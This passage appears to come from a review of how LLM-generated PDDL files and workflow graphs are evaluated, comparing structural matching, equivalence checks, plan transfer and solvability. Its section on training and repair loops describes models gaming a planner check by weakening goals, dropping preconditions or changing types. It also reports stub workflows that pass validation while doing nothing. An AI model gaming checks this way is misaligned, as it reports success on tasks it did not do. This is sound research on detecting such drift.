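Rosa and colleagues compare structures by looking for a single renaming of the objects that makes two problem files identical. In their Blocksworld example, the reference starts with block a on block b, and with b and c on the table. Its goal is b on c. The generated file uses the names x, y and z for the blocks. It starts with y on z, and with z and x on the table, and its goal is z on x. Renaming y to a, z to b and x to c makes the files identical, so they match.

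This comparison can accept a wrong file. Suppose a red block and a blue block both start on the table, and the text asks for red on blue. A file with the goal of blue on red matches the reference once we swap the two names. The mistake goes undetected only because the blocks start in the same situation. In the briefcase story, swapping the dictionary and the paycheck would cause a mismatch, because only the paycheck starts in the briefcase.

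More often, the comparison rejects a correct file, because one file states a fact that the other leaves implicit.

### Equivalent goals in Planetarium

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, deal with implicit facts by comparing goal states instead of written goals. They call two problems with the same actions equivalent if some one-to-one matching f between their facts turns one problem into the other. For the initial states s₁ and s₂, the condition is

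s₂ = { f(p) : p ∈ s₁ }

The same must hold for the set of all states, the set of goal states and the actions.

Suppose a Blocksworld task has exactly three blocks, and the goal is a on b and b on c. Then c must be on the table, nothing can be on a, and the robot arm must be empty. A file that adds these three facts to the goal describes the same problem. With a fourth block, none of these facts follows, because that block could be under c, on top of a or in the arm. A program that adds the implied facts to a goal therefore needs the rules of the domain.

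The algorithm has four steps:

1. Turn the initial state and the goal of each file into graphs. Each object and each fact is a node, and edges connect a fact to the objects it mentions.
2. Decide the easy cases. If the files have different numbers of objects, or their initial states can't be matched, they are not equivalent. If the complete graphs already match, they are.
3. Otherwise, add to each goal every fact that is true in all goal states reachable from the start.
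4. Join each initial state to its completed goal, and look for a matching of objects that preserves every connection.

Zuo and colleagues prove that this procedure returns "equivalent" exactly when their definition is satisfied. They wrote the third step for three domains: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and a simplified Floor Tile (robots paint a floor). A second mode handles requests that don't specify which blocks to use, like "make a tower of height 3". It matches the initial states and the goals separately, so any choice of blocks counts as correct.

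The proof compares two files, so it can't show whether the reference is the only reasonable reading of the text. The definition of equivalence also requires the objects to match, so a file with one extra ball that no step needs isn't equivalent to the reference, even if every plan for the reference still works. Names don't affect equivalence, so the file with the red and blue blocks swapped still counts as equivalent.

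The benchmark pairs 145,918 text descriptions with reference files. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote files that a program could parse in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Since a file equivalent to a solvable reference is also solvable, about 74% of the solvable files described a different problem. A researcher who ran only the planner and counted every solvable file as correct would report almost four times the actual success rate.

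### Accepted and matching files in Rosa and colleagues' experiments

Rosa and colleagues tested a more demanding check on 60 tasks per run. Their pipeline accepts a problem file only if it parses, fits the given domain, has a plan that VAL confirms, and passes review by a critic, a language model that compares the file with the text. If a file fails, the model gets feedback and up to two more attempts. The main experiments use GPT-4.1 mini as both writer and critic. The researchers use the reference file only to score the results afterwards.

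The table shows results as percentages of completed tasks. "Puzzles" means the three Planetarium domains, and "transport" means the depot, logistics and satellite domains. The descriptions come from Planetarium or a second benchmark, AutoPlanBench. "Match" means a match up to renaming.

| Tasks | Example in prompt | Accepted | Match | Accepted, no match | Match, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
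| Planetarium puzzles | no | 50.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Planetarium puzzles | yes | 58.3 | 41.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| AutoPlanBench puzzles | no | 77.2 | 84.2 | 12.3 | 19.3 |
| AutoPlanBench puzzles | yes | 75.0 | 71.4 | 19.6 | 16.1 |
| AutoPlanBench transport | no | 41.7 | 56.7 | 3.3 | 18.3 |
| AutoPlanBench transport | yes | 48.3 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| Temporal and numeric | no | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
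| Temporal and numeric | yes | 73.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the pipeline accepted 35 of the 60 files, and 12 of those 35, about a third, didn't match the reference. The planner alone would have accepted all 50 files it solved. At most 25 of those matched, so at least half differed from the reference. The differences weren't just notational, because the share of files equivalent under Planetarium's definition was also 41.7%.

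The averages combine very different results across domains. Without an example in the prompt, the pipeline accepted 90% of the Blocksworld files from Planetarium, 60% of the Floor Tile files and none of the Gripper files. The critic's objections in Gripper mostly concerned small facts about the starting situation, such as where a ball is or whether a gripper is free. With one example in the prompt, the pipeline accepted half of the Gripper files.

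AutoPlanBench texts are easier to translate back because a program writes them by filling in sentence templates from the reference file, so each text states the objects, the initial state and the goal explicitly. This may be why match rates on the same three puzzles are so much higher. It also makes those results a poor guide to results on descriptions that people write for each other, which leave more out.

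### Correct files that the pipeline rejected

On the transport domains, in each of two runs, one with an example and one without, 11 of 60 files (18.3%) matched the reference but failed the pipeline's checks. Only two files passed without matching the reference in the run with an example, and only one did in the run without.

The critic is the most likely cause. GPT-5.5 later wrote 60 files for these domains, 59 of which matched the references. Fast Downward solved them all, so the planner can handle the reference tasks. Rosa and colleagues also found in a small manual audit that their critic sometimes rejects faithful files.

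A wrong rejection can do further damage, because the pipeline then has the model repair a file that was fine. On the transport domains, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 66.7% of first drafts to 56.7% of final files without an example, and from 71.7% to 65.0% with one. The acceptance rate hardly changed without an example and stayed the same with one, so it would not have revealed this harm.

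### When a mismatch is not an error

The gap between passing the check and matching the reference is widest for the temporal and numeric tasks. They come from six variants of older competition domains in which actions take time or use up quantities. With one example in the prompt, the pipeline accepted 44 of 60 files, but only four matched the reference.

Rosa and colleagues warn against counting the other 40 as wrong. They say a failed match shows only that the model did not reproduce the benchmark's particular encoding, and that the file may still be a valid description of the task. The comparison is especially strict here because it also requires the same starting quantities and the same objective, such as minimising fuel. No one has programmed an equivalence check for these domains, so the harmless differences can't be separated from the rest.

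Some of the differences are certainly errors. The researchers list missing objectives and incomplete starting quantities among the typical failures. Suppose the text asks for a delivery that uses as little fuel as possible, but the file omits this objective. A planner still finds a plan that VAL confirms is valid, but the truck may take a route that wastes fuel.

The appendix repeats the experiments with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The results, again in per cent, show how much a mismatch can mean for different models:

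| Tasks | Example in prompt | GPT-5.5 accepted | GPT-5.5 match | Opus 4.7 accepted | Opus 4.7 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium puzzles | no | 100 | 81.4 | 100 | 76.7 |
| Planetarium puzzles | yes | 98.3 | 91.4 | 100 | 96.7 |
| AutoPlanBench transport | no | 100 | 66.7 | 93.2 | 61.0 |
| AutoPlanBench transport | yes | 100 | 98.3 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Temporal and numeric | no | 98.3 | 6.7 | 93.3 | 25.0 |
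| Temporal and numeric | yes | 96.7 | 13.3 | 100 | 21.7 |

On the AutoPlanBench puzzles, both models reached at least 98% on every measure.

In the first row, 14 of Opus 4.7's 60 files fail to match the reference, but all 60 are equivalent to it under Planetarium's definition, so all 14 mismatches are false alarms. For GPT-5.5, seven of 11 mismatches are false alarms and four are real differences. For GPT-4.1 mini in the same setting, four of 48 mismatches are false alarms. A structural mismatch is therefore good evidence of an error in the weaker model's files but poor evidence in the stronger models' files.

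This makes the low match rates in the bottom rows hard to interpret. On the transport domains, a single example raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 66.7% to 98.3%. The example probably showed the model which conventions the reference files follow, since one example is unlikely to fix a misunderstanding of a third of the texts. Opus 4.7 stayed at about two thirds. It may have used a different convention throughout one of the three domains, but this is a guess, since Rosa and colleagues don't break the figure down by domain.

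The drift rate on the Planetarium puzzles has clearly fallen. Every file that GPT-5.5 wrote without an example had a plan, and 93.2% were equivalent to the reference, so the drift rate was about 7%. The pipeline allowed repairs, but they did not change this figure. The sample was much smaller than the one behind GPT-4o's 74%, the tasks were small, with 8.2 objects on average, and the domain file was given.

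### Running each model's plans in the other

For future work, Rosa and colleagues suggest also checking whether a plan for the generated problem solves the reference problem, and vice versa. This avoids comparing notation.

In *SPAR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this method on domain files for drones. Their dataset has 30 domains, from parcel delivery to watering plants, with nine problems each. A language model writes the actions from short descriptions, and a planner then looks for plans. VAL replays each plan from the generated domain in the reference domain (a test the researchers call feasibility) and the reference plan in the generated domain (interpretability).

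Suppose the reference domain requires a drone to have a charged battery to fly, and the generated domain omits this. The reference plan (recharge, fly, take a photo) also works in the generated domain. But the planner finds a shorter plan there that skips recharging, and that plan fails in the reference domain. Only testing the generated domain's plan in the reference domain reveals the missing precondition.

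If the battery is full at the start of the test problem, both tests pass despite the mistake. Plan transfer only samples a model's behaviour, so it can't prove that two models are equivalent. It can also reject a good model. For example, if the generated domain splits "take photo" into "aim" and "shoot", its plans don't run in the reference domain, although a drone could follow them. Replaying checks whether a plan is valid but not how much fuel it uses, so a file without the fuel objective would pass.

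The best of the tested methods solved 257 of the 270 problems (95.19%), after a checker had reported syntax errors back to the model and the researchers had fixed the remaining ones by hand. Huang and colleagues stress that a solved problem need not have a meaningful solution. In one of their comparisons, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the solving rate by about 16% over a plain prompt with two examples, but slightly lowered both feasibility and interpretability. A team choosing between these prompts by solving rate alone would have got less faithful domains.

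Interpretability was consistently higher than feasibility. Missing preconditions would produce this pattern, because removing a precondition never breaks a reference plan but can allow new plans that the reference forbids. A language model also rewrote each problem to fit the generated domain, and errors in that step could also contribute.

Other evidence points to preconditions as the weak spot, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a planner to catch mistakes. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, had nine language models generate about 100 domains and compared each part with a reference using the F1 score, which is high only if a domain includes most of the correct items and few wrong ones. With the two better methods and up to three rounds of syntax correction, about 93% of the files parsed. The average score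 was about 86 for predicates and 70 for effects, but only 64 for preconditions. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that texts usually state what an action does and leave its conditions implicit.

### Known routes to a molecule

Another way to use a reference is to record one correct sequence of actions and compare the planner's output with it. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to find reactions that produce it. The benchmark comes from 368 recorded routes with several reactions each. In the planning model, each reaction is an action that needs certain molecules and produces others.

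The solve rate is the share of tasks for which Fast Downward finds any route, and path accuracy is the share for which that route matches the recorded one. All seven language models scored zero on both measures when they had to write the planning files directly from strings that encode molecular structures. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached a solve rate of 100% and a path accuracy of 98.6% when they worked in stages, first matching names to molecules, then listing the inputs and products of each reaction, and then writing the PDDL files. Their scores were the same whether the researchers supplied correct intermediate results or each stage received the model's own output from the previous one.

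At most 1.4% of the solved tasks drifted by this measure, and some of those routes may be valid alternatives, because a chemist can often make the same molecule in more than one way. This rate is much lower than in the other studies, but in the last stage the model only has to transcribe a structured list of reactions. It does not have to infer unstated preconditions from the text.

A matching route is evidence only about the part of the file that the plan uses. In separate tests of the PDDL stage, the same two models scored about 93% for reproducing the reactions as actions. Those tests included larger files, with up to 1,000 actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a planner could return the recorded route from a file in which dozens of other reactions are wrong. Those errors don't matter to a chemist who wants only this molecule, but they would matter to anyone who reuses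 the file for another one.

### A manual audit of ten dependency graphs

Dependency graphs rarely have a reference file, so people have to compare them with the text themselves. *RegulAR* (Ye, Xu et al., 2026) reports such a comparison for an assistant that guides people through practical tasks with an augmented-reality headset. GPT-5 turned ten sets of instructions into graphs with 118 steps and 176 actions in total. The instructions covered recipes, drinks, craft and science projects, and meeting setup. All ten graphs passed an automated check that they had no cycles, that every identifier was unique and that all dependencies were valid.

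The researchers then went through the graphs by hand and found these average error rates:

| Type of error | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 0.7% |
| Instructions split into steps wrongly | 2.1% |
| Wrong dependencies | 3.3% |
| Wrong actions | 5.2% |

Most of the errors came from squeezing repeated, optional or simultaneous actions into too compact a form.

These rates look much better than the match rates for PDDL files, but they are measured per action rather than per file. An error rate of 5.2% among 176 actions is roughly nine wrong actions, or almost one per graph. If one wrong action made the whole graph a mismatch, as it would in Rosa and colleagues' structural comparison, most of the ten graphs might fail. Ye and colleagues don't report how many graphs were free of errors. Which unit is more useful depends on the task, since a cook can ignore one odd step in a recipe,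 but a single missing approval can make a payment procedure unusable.

The sample is also small and easy, with ten short household and office procedures, and the people who built the system did the audit. But the result confirms on real output what the altered casserole graphs suggested.

### Valid workflows that do nothing

*Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a commercial product, IBM's Concert Workflows. Staff describe an IT task in plain language, such as closing a network port, and the product generates a workflow of ready-made blocks. The researchers ran six language models on 29 real requests, eight times each, with an old and a new version of the product's generation pipeline.

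They call a workflow a structural success if it follows the required format, refers to existing blocks, connects inputs and outputs of the right types, and displays correctly. This is a check of the fields, without a search for a plan. To find out whether the workflows did what users had asked, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded three valid workflows per request. A request counted as satisfied if at least two of the three passed. The results for the new pipeline are, in per cent:

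| Model | Structural success | Requests satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5 | 55.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 96.1 | 44.8 |
| Mistral Small | 95.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.1 | 34.5 |
| Granite 4 Small | 84.1 | 17.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.8 | 6.9 |

gpt-oss-120b has the best structural score of the models but the worst score for satisfying requests. According to the grader's explanations, under the new pipeline it often produced a workflow whose only block was a comment that the necessary actions weren't available. Such a workflow is valid because it contains almost nothing that could be invalid. The new pipeline raised the model's structural success from 82.8% to 97.8%, while the share of satisfied requests fell from 24.1% to 6.9%.

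Because the grader saw only valid workflows, the second column comes close to measuring drift directly. Between 45% and 93% of requests ended in valid workflows that, for the most part, didn't do the job. But the researchers graded only workflows at least 40% as large as the largest valid one for the same model and request, which may have excluded some stubs. More importantly, the standard of comparison is one language model's opinion. Wrenn and colleagues are still building a set of expert-written workflows to test that opinion against. Until that set is ready, the ranking of the models is more credible than the exact percentages. No expert is needed to recognize the stubs, such as a comment where the workflow should close a port.

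### Garg and colleagues' scores against known traces

To evaluate PADME, the successor to SOPStruct, Garg and colleagues use known sequences of actions. An agent follows the generated graph and calls software tools, and a program compares its calls with one recorded trace. They report four scores:

- **Prefix match length:** the number of actions before the first deviation from the trace.
- **Prefix accuracy:** that number divided by the length of the longer of the two sequences.
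- **Sequential match:** 1 if the sequences are identical, otherwise 0.
- **Final match:** 1 if the last actions are the same, otherwise 0.

Suppose the recorded trace for the casserole is to butter the dish, mix, place, dot and bake. Three attempts would score as follows:

| Attempt | Prefix length | Prefix accuracy | Sequential match | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out "dot" | 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
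| Mixes before buttering the dish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds "serve" at the end | 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

The second attempt makes a good casserole but gets the lowest prefix accuracy, because the count stops at the first deviation from the reference. The first attempt leaves out a step and still gets full marks for its last action. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that several sequences can complete the same task, and they recommend looking at all four scores together.

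Their experiments cover recipes, business processes and two simulated environments, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for experiments. All methods use GPT-4. The table compares PADME with the best of four methods that work directly from the text, in per cent:

| Dataset | Sequential match, PADME | Best other method | Final match, PADME | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 64 | 7 | 87 | 31 |
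| ALFWorld | 62 | 52 | 69 | 62 |
| ScienceWorld | 16 | 18 | 74 | 63 |
| Business processes | 30 | 47 | 74 | 74 |

The recipes and business processes come from the same sources as those in the SOPStruct experiments. Garg and colleagues reported 100% for structure, while the later system reproduces the whole trace for 64% of the recipe tasks and 30% of the business tasks.

The difference can't be read as a drift rate, because almost everything else changed too. PADME first removes text that doesn't call for action, and its graphs have decision nodes. The recipes, previously separate procedures, are now one book that becomes a single graph of about 80 nodes. The tasks are also harder, because some requests contain irrelevant details or ask only what the cook could make from a few ingredients. Even with a perfect graph, the agent can choose the wrong branch or pass the wrong value to a tool.

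A structural error in the graph won't always make the execution fail. If the maintenance branch of the spindle procedure is wrong, a run in which the spindle passes its test won't reveal it. Garg and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the scores still reflect the quality of the graph because any structural error will cause a failure.

The business processes also raise the question of whether the recorded trace is a good standard. Garg and colleagues attribute PADME's sequential match of 30% to the flexible order of steps in this dataset, but the other four methods face the same flexibility and reach 37% to 47%. PADME follows the recorded path longest, for 5.15 actions on average against 3.42 for the next best method, so it seems to leave it late. The scores don't show whether it then makes an error or just finishes in a different valid order. In the short 2026 conference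 version, Garg and colleagues report only the final match, on which PADME is never behind.

We could test the graphs more directly, without the agent, by checking whether the recorded trace is one of the orders that the graph allows. Buttering the dish before or after mixing would then make no difference, and a graph without the "dot" step would fail. But this test would also miss some errors. A graph that lists the right steps with no dependencies between them would always pass, because it allows every order, including the recorded one.

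## What happens when a model is trained or prompted to pass the check?

Researchers use a planner's result to measure finished output, but also as a reward in training and as the stopping condition for repair loops. In these last two uses, the result influences what the model writes, and a model that writes its own rules and goal can pass the check without describing the task correctly.

### A cheaper way to pass

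Suppose a language model translates the briefcase story but forgets the "take out" action, so the planner finds the task unsolvable. The right repair is to add the action. But the model can also delete one line of the goal:

```
; goal before the repair
(:goal (and (at briefcase office) (at dictionary office)
            (at paycheck home)))

; weakened goal
(:goal (and (at briefcase office) (at dictionary office)))
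```

The weakened task has a two-action plan that takes the paycheck to the office. The planner reports success for either repair, and deleting a line is easier than writing a correct action.

A model can learn to weaken goals without intending to cheat. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, so it reinforces a file that passes because of a weakened goal as much as a faithful one. It also mostly favors leaving requirements out, because an omission never turns a pass into a failure, while including a correct requirement may cause the file to fail and earn no reward.

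How much room the model has depends on what it writes:

| The model writes | Ways to pass without being faithful |
|---|---|
| Only the plan, for a trusted task | None |
| The problem file | Weaken the goal, or declare false starting facts |
| The domain file | Drop preconditions, or give actions effects they don't have |
| Both files | All of the above, or change the types of objects throughout |

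In the logistics domain, for example, trucks drive within a city and aeroplanes fly between cities. Changing a truck's type to aeroplane in the files lets it fly too.

### Training on solvability alone

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters when the model writes both files. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on four standard domains from the PlanBench benchmark: Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld (the same puzzle with meaningless names), Logistics and Gripper. They counted an output as solved if Fast Downward found a plan for it within 60 seconds.

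A reference checker then compares the solved outputs with reference files. It plays no part in the training. An output passes if it meets three conditions:

- After the checker has matched up the names, the goal is equivalent to the reference goal.
- The objects and their types agree with those of the original task.
- The actions have matching preconditions and effects, and the plan also works under the reference rules.

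For each task i, let Sᵢ be 1 if the planner solves the output and 0 otherwise. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the output is solved and also passes the reference checker. For N tasks, the three measures are

solvability = Σ Sᵢ / N

faithful success = Σ Cᵢ / N

drift rate = Σ Sᵢ(1 − Cᵢ) / Σ Sᵢ

The baseline is LLM+P, in which a language model translates the text into PDDL with the help of examples and a planner does the rest. The results, in per cent, also include the researchers' remedy, with and without a component called the Judge:

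| Method | Solvability | Faithful success | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | 35.5 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| Training on solvability alone | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Remedy without the Judge | 44.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 |
| Full remedy | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

Training on solvability alone produced more solvable outputs than the baseline but fewer faithful ones, so a team that tracked only solvability would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

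LLM+P used GPT-4o, so the comparison is not quite fair. But when Zhang and colleagues ran it with Qwen2.5-7B and up to six attempts per task, the results were similar, with 34.8% solvability, 27.1% faithful success and a 22.1% drift rate.

The fall in faithful success could be chance. The published error margins imply about 100 tasks per domain, so the drop of 2.7 percentage points is about 11 tasks out of 400. The drift rate rose from roughly 29 of 142 solved tasks to 57 of 159, which is less likely to be chance.

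The averages also hide large differences between domains. Faithful success was lower than with LLM+P in Blocksworld (51% against 75%) and Mystery Blocksworld (9% against 26%), but higher in Logistics (22% against 12%) and Gripper (20% against 0%). The planner's feedback therefore seems to help where the baseline rarely produces anything solvable.

### Types of drift

Zhang and colleagues sort the unfaithful outputs into four types. Multiplying their percentages by the drift rates gives each type as a percentage of all solved outputs. The examples are illustrative and do not come from their data.

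| Type | Example | LLM+P | Solvability alone | Full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened goal | The paycheck may end up anywhere | 6.4 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Wrong objects or types | A truck is an aeroplane | 3.8 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Wrong action rules | "Move" leaves the briefcase's contents behind | 7.0 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Missing constraint | A truck has no load limit | 3.2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

Weakened goals and wrong types are about twice as common after training on solvability alone, while wrong action rules are only slightly more common. This is expected because weakening a goal can only help a file pass, while a wrong action rule can just as easily make the task unsolvable.

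Wrong action rules make up almost half of the drift that remains under the full remedy because the other types have fallen further, not because wrong rules have become more frequent.

### Actor, Judge and Editor

In the remedy, one model plays three roles. The Actor drafts both files. The Judge receives the task text and the draft and gives a score between 0 and 1. If the planner can't solve the draft, the Editor revises it up to five times, using the planner's error messages. The roles share about 95% of the model's parameters.

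The Actor's reward is b₀ + 0.3s, where b₀ is 1 if the planner solves the first draft and 0 otherwise, and s is the Judge's score. The Editor's reward is b − 0.1T, where T is the number of revisions and b is 1 if the planner solves the final version and 0 otherwise. The Judge learns to predict whether the planner will solve the draft. None of the three is given a reference file during training.

The planner solved 46.2% of the first drafts and 70.8% of the final versions, and most of the gain came from the first two revisions. The same model also outscored GPT-4o, prompted to think step by step, on tasks with a recorded answer, where weakening a goal doesn't help. It got 90% of the logic puzzles in ProntoQA right (GPT-4o got 66%), 48% of a set of trip-planning tasks (8%) and 40% of a set of calendar tasks (34%).

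### Why would the Judge reduce drift?

The drift rate was 33.3% without the Judge and 6.4% with it, so the Judge appears to matter a great deal, though it is less clear why.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal Judge would reproduce the planner's result. The Actor's reward would then be 1.3 for every solvable draft and 0 for every other draft, which favours the same drafts as the planner alone. An ideal Judge would therefore not discourage weakened goals. If the actual Judge's scores do discourage them, that is because it predicts the planner's result imperfectly.

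The Judge's errors may be useful because it also receives the task text. If drafts that don't match the text often fail in training, the Judge may learn to score them low even when they are solvable. The scores are consistent with this. Across 3,110 candidate files, the average score was 0.19 for unsolved files, 0.48 for solved but unfaithful files, and 0.76 for faithful ones. Among the solved files, a randomly chosen faithful file scored higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one 89% of the time.

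The effect on the reward is modest, however. With these averages, a faithful draft receives about 1.23, an unfaithful draft that passes receives 1.14, and a draft that fails receives 0.06. The Actor therefore still gets far more reward for a passing draft with a weakened goal than for a faithful draft that fails. Further training could also reduce the faithful draft's advantage, because the Judge's own training treats a low score for a solvable file as an error.

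A simpler explanation is that the full system learned to write better PDDL and so makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Hiding the task text from the Judge would be a good test. If the drift rate stayed low, the text would not be what makes the Judge useful.

The paper also offers two mathematical arguments. The first bounds the expected gap between the Judge's score and true correctness by ε + δ, where ε is how often solvability and correctness disagree and δ is the Judge's error in predicting the planner. The bound is true, but it helps only if ε is small, which is the question in dispute. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues cite small gaps in earlier work on models such as GPT-4o, but those models weren't rewarded for solvability. In their own experiments, the gap was 7.2 percentage points for LLM+P and 14.2 for training on solvability alone.

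The other argument concerns reward hacking, or raising the reward without raising correctness. According to the theorem, the Actor's possible gain from hacking grows with the square root of the number of parameters it can change without affecting the Judge or the Editor. With shared parameters, that number is small. The proof assumes that every change to the shared parameters affects the Judge or the Editor, and that the direction of hacking is random. Neither assumption is safe. The theorem also leaves out the most worrying case, a change that makes both the Actor and the Editor weaken goals. Such a change would raise both rewards, because the Editor's reward also depends on solvability.

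Three separate models solved 0% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with the theorem. But a system that exploits the planner should have high solvability and low faithfulness, so a score of zero looks more like training that failed altogether. In the same experiment, an Actor and Editor without a Judge also solved 0%, although elsewhere the paper reports 13% faithful success in this domain for the system without its Judge. A faithful output has to be solvable, so these two results can't describe the same system.

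The low drift rate is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and four well-known domains. It is too early to expect the same from a Judge in a domain the model has never encountered.

### Repairing until the planner is satisfied

A repair loop creates similar pressure to pass the check. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, without further training, revise its files in response to the planner's error messages, again with six attempts in total. Compared with six independent attempts, solvability rose from 34.8% to 49.8% and faithful success from 27.1% to 37.5%. The loop helped, but only about two thirds of the additional solved tasks were faithful, so solvability overstated its benefit by almost half.

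Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, tested repair with a fixed domain file. The model writes only the problem file and gets up to five rounds of feedback from a validator and Fast Downward. They tested fine-tuned models on 1,000 tasks from 13 domains. "Overlap" is the number of facts that the generated file shares with the reference, divided by the number of facts in either file. "Plan agreement" is the share of tasks for which the planner's results for the two files are about the same. The table shows each measure before and after adding repair, in per cent:

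| Model | Planner success | Overlap | Plan agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1 → 80.7 | 82.5 → 82.8 | 80.1 → 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 → 78.9 | 81.2 → 80.8 | 77.0 → 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.6 → 58.3 | 55.2 → 57.0 | 56.0 → 58.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.7 → 37.6 | 29.2 → 31.5 | 30.5 → 38.4 |

For Qwen3-8B, planner success rose while overlap fell by 0.4 points, a change too small to mean much. Plan agreement rose for all four models, so the loop seems to have done little harm in this setting.

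The setting favoured repair because the model couldn't change the actions, the prompts asked for minimal edits, and Jiang and colleagues had kept only solvable tasks. Since every task had a solution, making the file solvable was always the right aim. In one of their examples, a problem file lacks a connection between two places, and the model adds it after feedback from the planner. If the text had said that the road between them was closed, the same edit would have been wrong, but the file would still have passed the check. A user who asks for something impossible needs to know that, but the loop keeps prompting the model for changes until the task has a solution or the rounds run out.

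Their training recipe has a related gap. It includes pairs of files that set the reference, as the better example, against a file that is either unsolvable or leads to a much worse plan. A weakened goal usually leads to a shorter plan, so these pairs would probably leave out files with weakened goals.

### Passing tests that a model wrote

Solvability can also be used as a filter. *UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extracts a small PDDL domain from each of 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. For each domain, a language model writes five test problems of increasing difficulty. If the planner solves fewer than three, the model revises the domain using the planner's feedback. Another language model then checks the plan for the hardest solved problem for violations of common sense, such as trying to stack an object on itself. The system discards a domain that hasn't passed both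 checks after five rounds.

The model that writes the test problems sees the task and the predicates but not the actions, so it can't tailor the problems to faulty actions. But the planner still can't detect missing preconditions. Ye and colleagues report that without the common-sense check, the domains were solvable but missed essential parts of the task's logic.

They also compared two ways of using the domains on unseen household and desktop tasks. One picked the most similar small domain for each task, and the other merged 40 small domains into a larger one. Both reached 100% solvability on the test problems, but the first succeeded on only 19% of the actual tasks and the second on 85%. A domain can describe its own video correctly and still lack the actions for a new task, so these failures aren't necessarily drift. But the researchers couldn't have used the solvability score to choose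 between the two methods.

### Simulator feedback and feedback from the text

*Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates feedback on a workflow graph's structure from feedback on whether it matches the source document. Its system, text2flow, runs each graph 10,000 times in a simulator that picks branches at random and records problems such as dead ends. A language model turns these problems into suggested repairs. A semantic agent translates parts of the graph back into text and compares them with the document. For example, it can flag a graph that allows two branches to be taken together where the document uses "otherwise".

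With GPT-4o, removing either source of feedback made the graphs worse, particularly at decision points and constraints. Ying and colleagues conclude that the two sources complement each other. This is plausible because a simulator can't check whether "otherwise" appears in the text, and a comparison of short passages can miss a dead end elsewhere in the graph.

The system still prioritizes structural complaints over semantic ones. It applies at most three suggestions per round, for two rounds. Structural complaints get points for how often the problem occurs, while semantic complaints get points only for resembling earlier feedback that the model failed to act on. The first round has no earlier feedback, so semantic complaints rank last.

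The model is also prompted to prefer adding or reconnecting steps over deleting them. In the insurance procedure, a rejected claim gets stuck after the letter. Connecting "send letter" to "archive" removes the dead end, but whether staff archive rejected claims can only be checked in the document. The prompt includes the document and a warning against inventing unrelated content, which should prevent some incorrect connections.

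The full system raised GPT-4o's F1 score for ordinary connections between steps from 0.434 to 0.484 and its score for conditional connections from 0.302 to 0.357. These scores penalise differences in wording as well as real errors. Even so, they are low for graphs that have been through two rounds of simulation and repair.

### Training with a trusted task

The shortcut disappears if the model writes only the plan. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to take a given domain and problem file and write out each action along with the state that follows. VAL checks these steps against the given files. A plan that leaves the paycheck in the briefcase fails, whatever the model writes about it.

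PDDL-Instruct raised Llama 3 8B's share of valid plans from 28% to 94% in Blocksworld, from 1% to 64% in Mystery Blocksworld and from 11% to 79% in Logistics, with 100 test tasks in each domain. Those results came from telling the model which precondition or effect was wrong, which worked better than telling it only whether an action was valid (89%, 49% and 72%). Because the PDDL files are trusted, these are real gains in planning. They don't extend to translating prose into PDDL, since the model never has to do that.

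Training on a trusted task also doesn't guarantee that the model learns a general skill. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) used VAL's result as a reward for a small model already trained on example plans. A valid plan scored 1, a plan that ran but missed the goal scored 0.1, and a plan with an unmet precondition scored -0.1. The partial credit leaves a minor loophole, because a short plan that runs but achieves nothing scores higher than a serious attempt with an unmet precondition. The loophole didn't affect the evaluation, which counted only valid plans.

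About 80% of the model's plans were valid in the ten domains used for training. It produced no valid plans in two domains it had not seen, one of which was a version of the briefcase domain.

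## Can a language model judge what the planner cannot see?

A planner never receives the source text, so many pipelines add a language model that does. The planner tests whether the structure works, and an LLM judge compares the structure with the text to find omissions, inventions and wrong goals. SOPStruct divides its six scores this way, and Rosa and colleagues make the same division with their critic.

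### What a judge adds and what it costs

One of the altered casserole graphs passed the planner's test even though its baking temperature was 530°F instead of the recipe's 350°F. A language model judge that receives both the recipe and the graph can catch this mismatch. It can also detect that the paycheck has been dropped from a goal, or that a payment graph has no step for the manager's approval.

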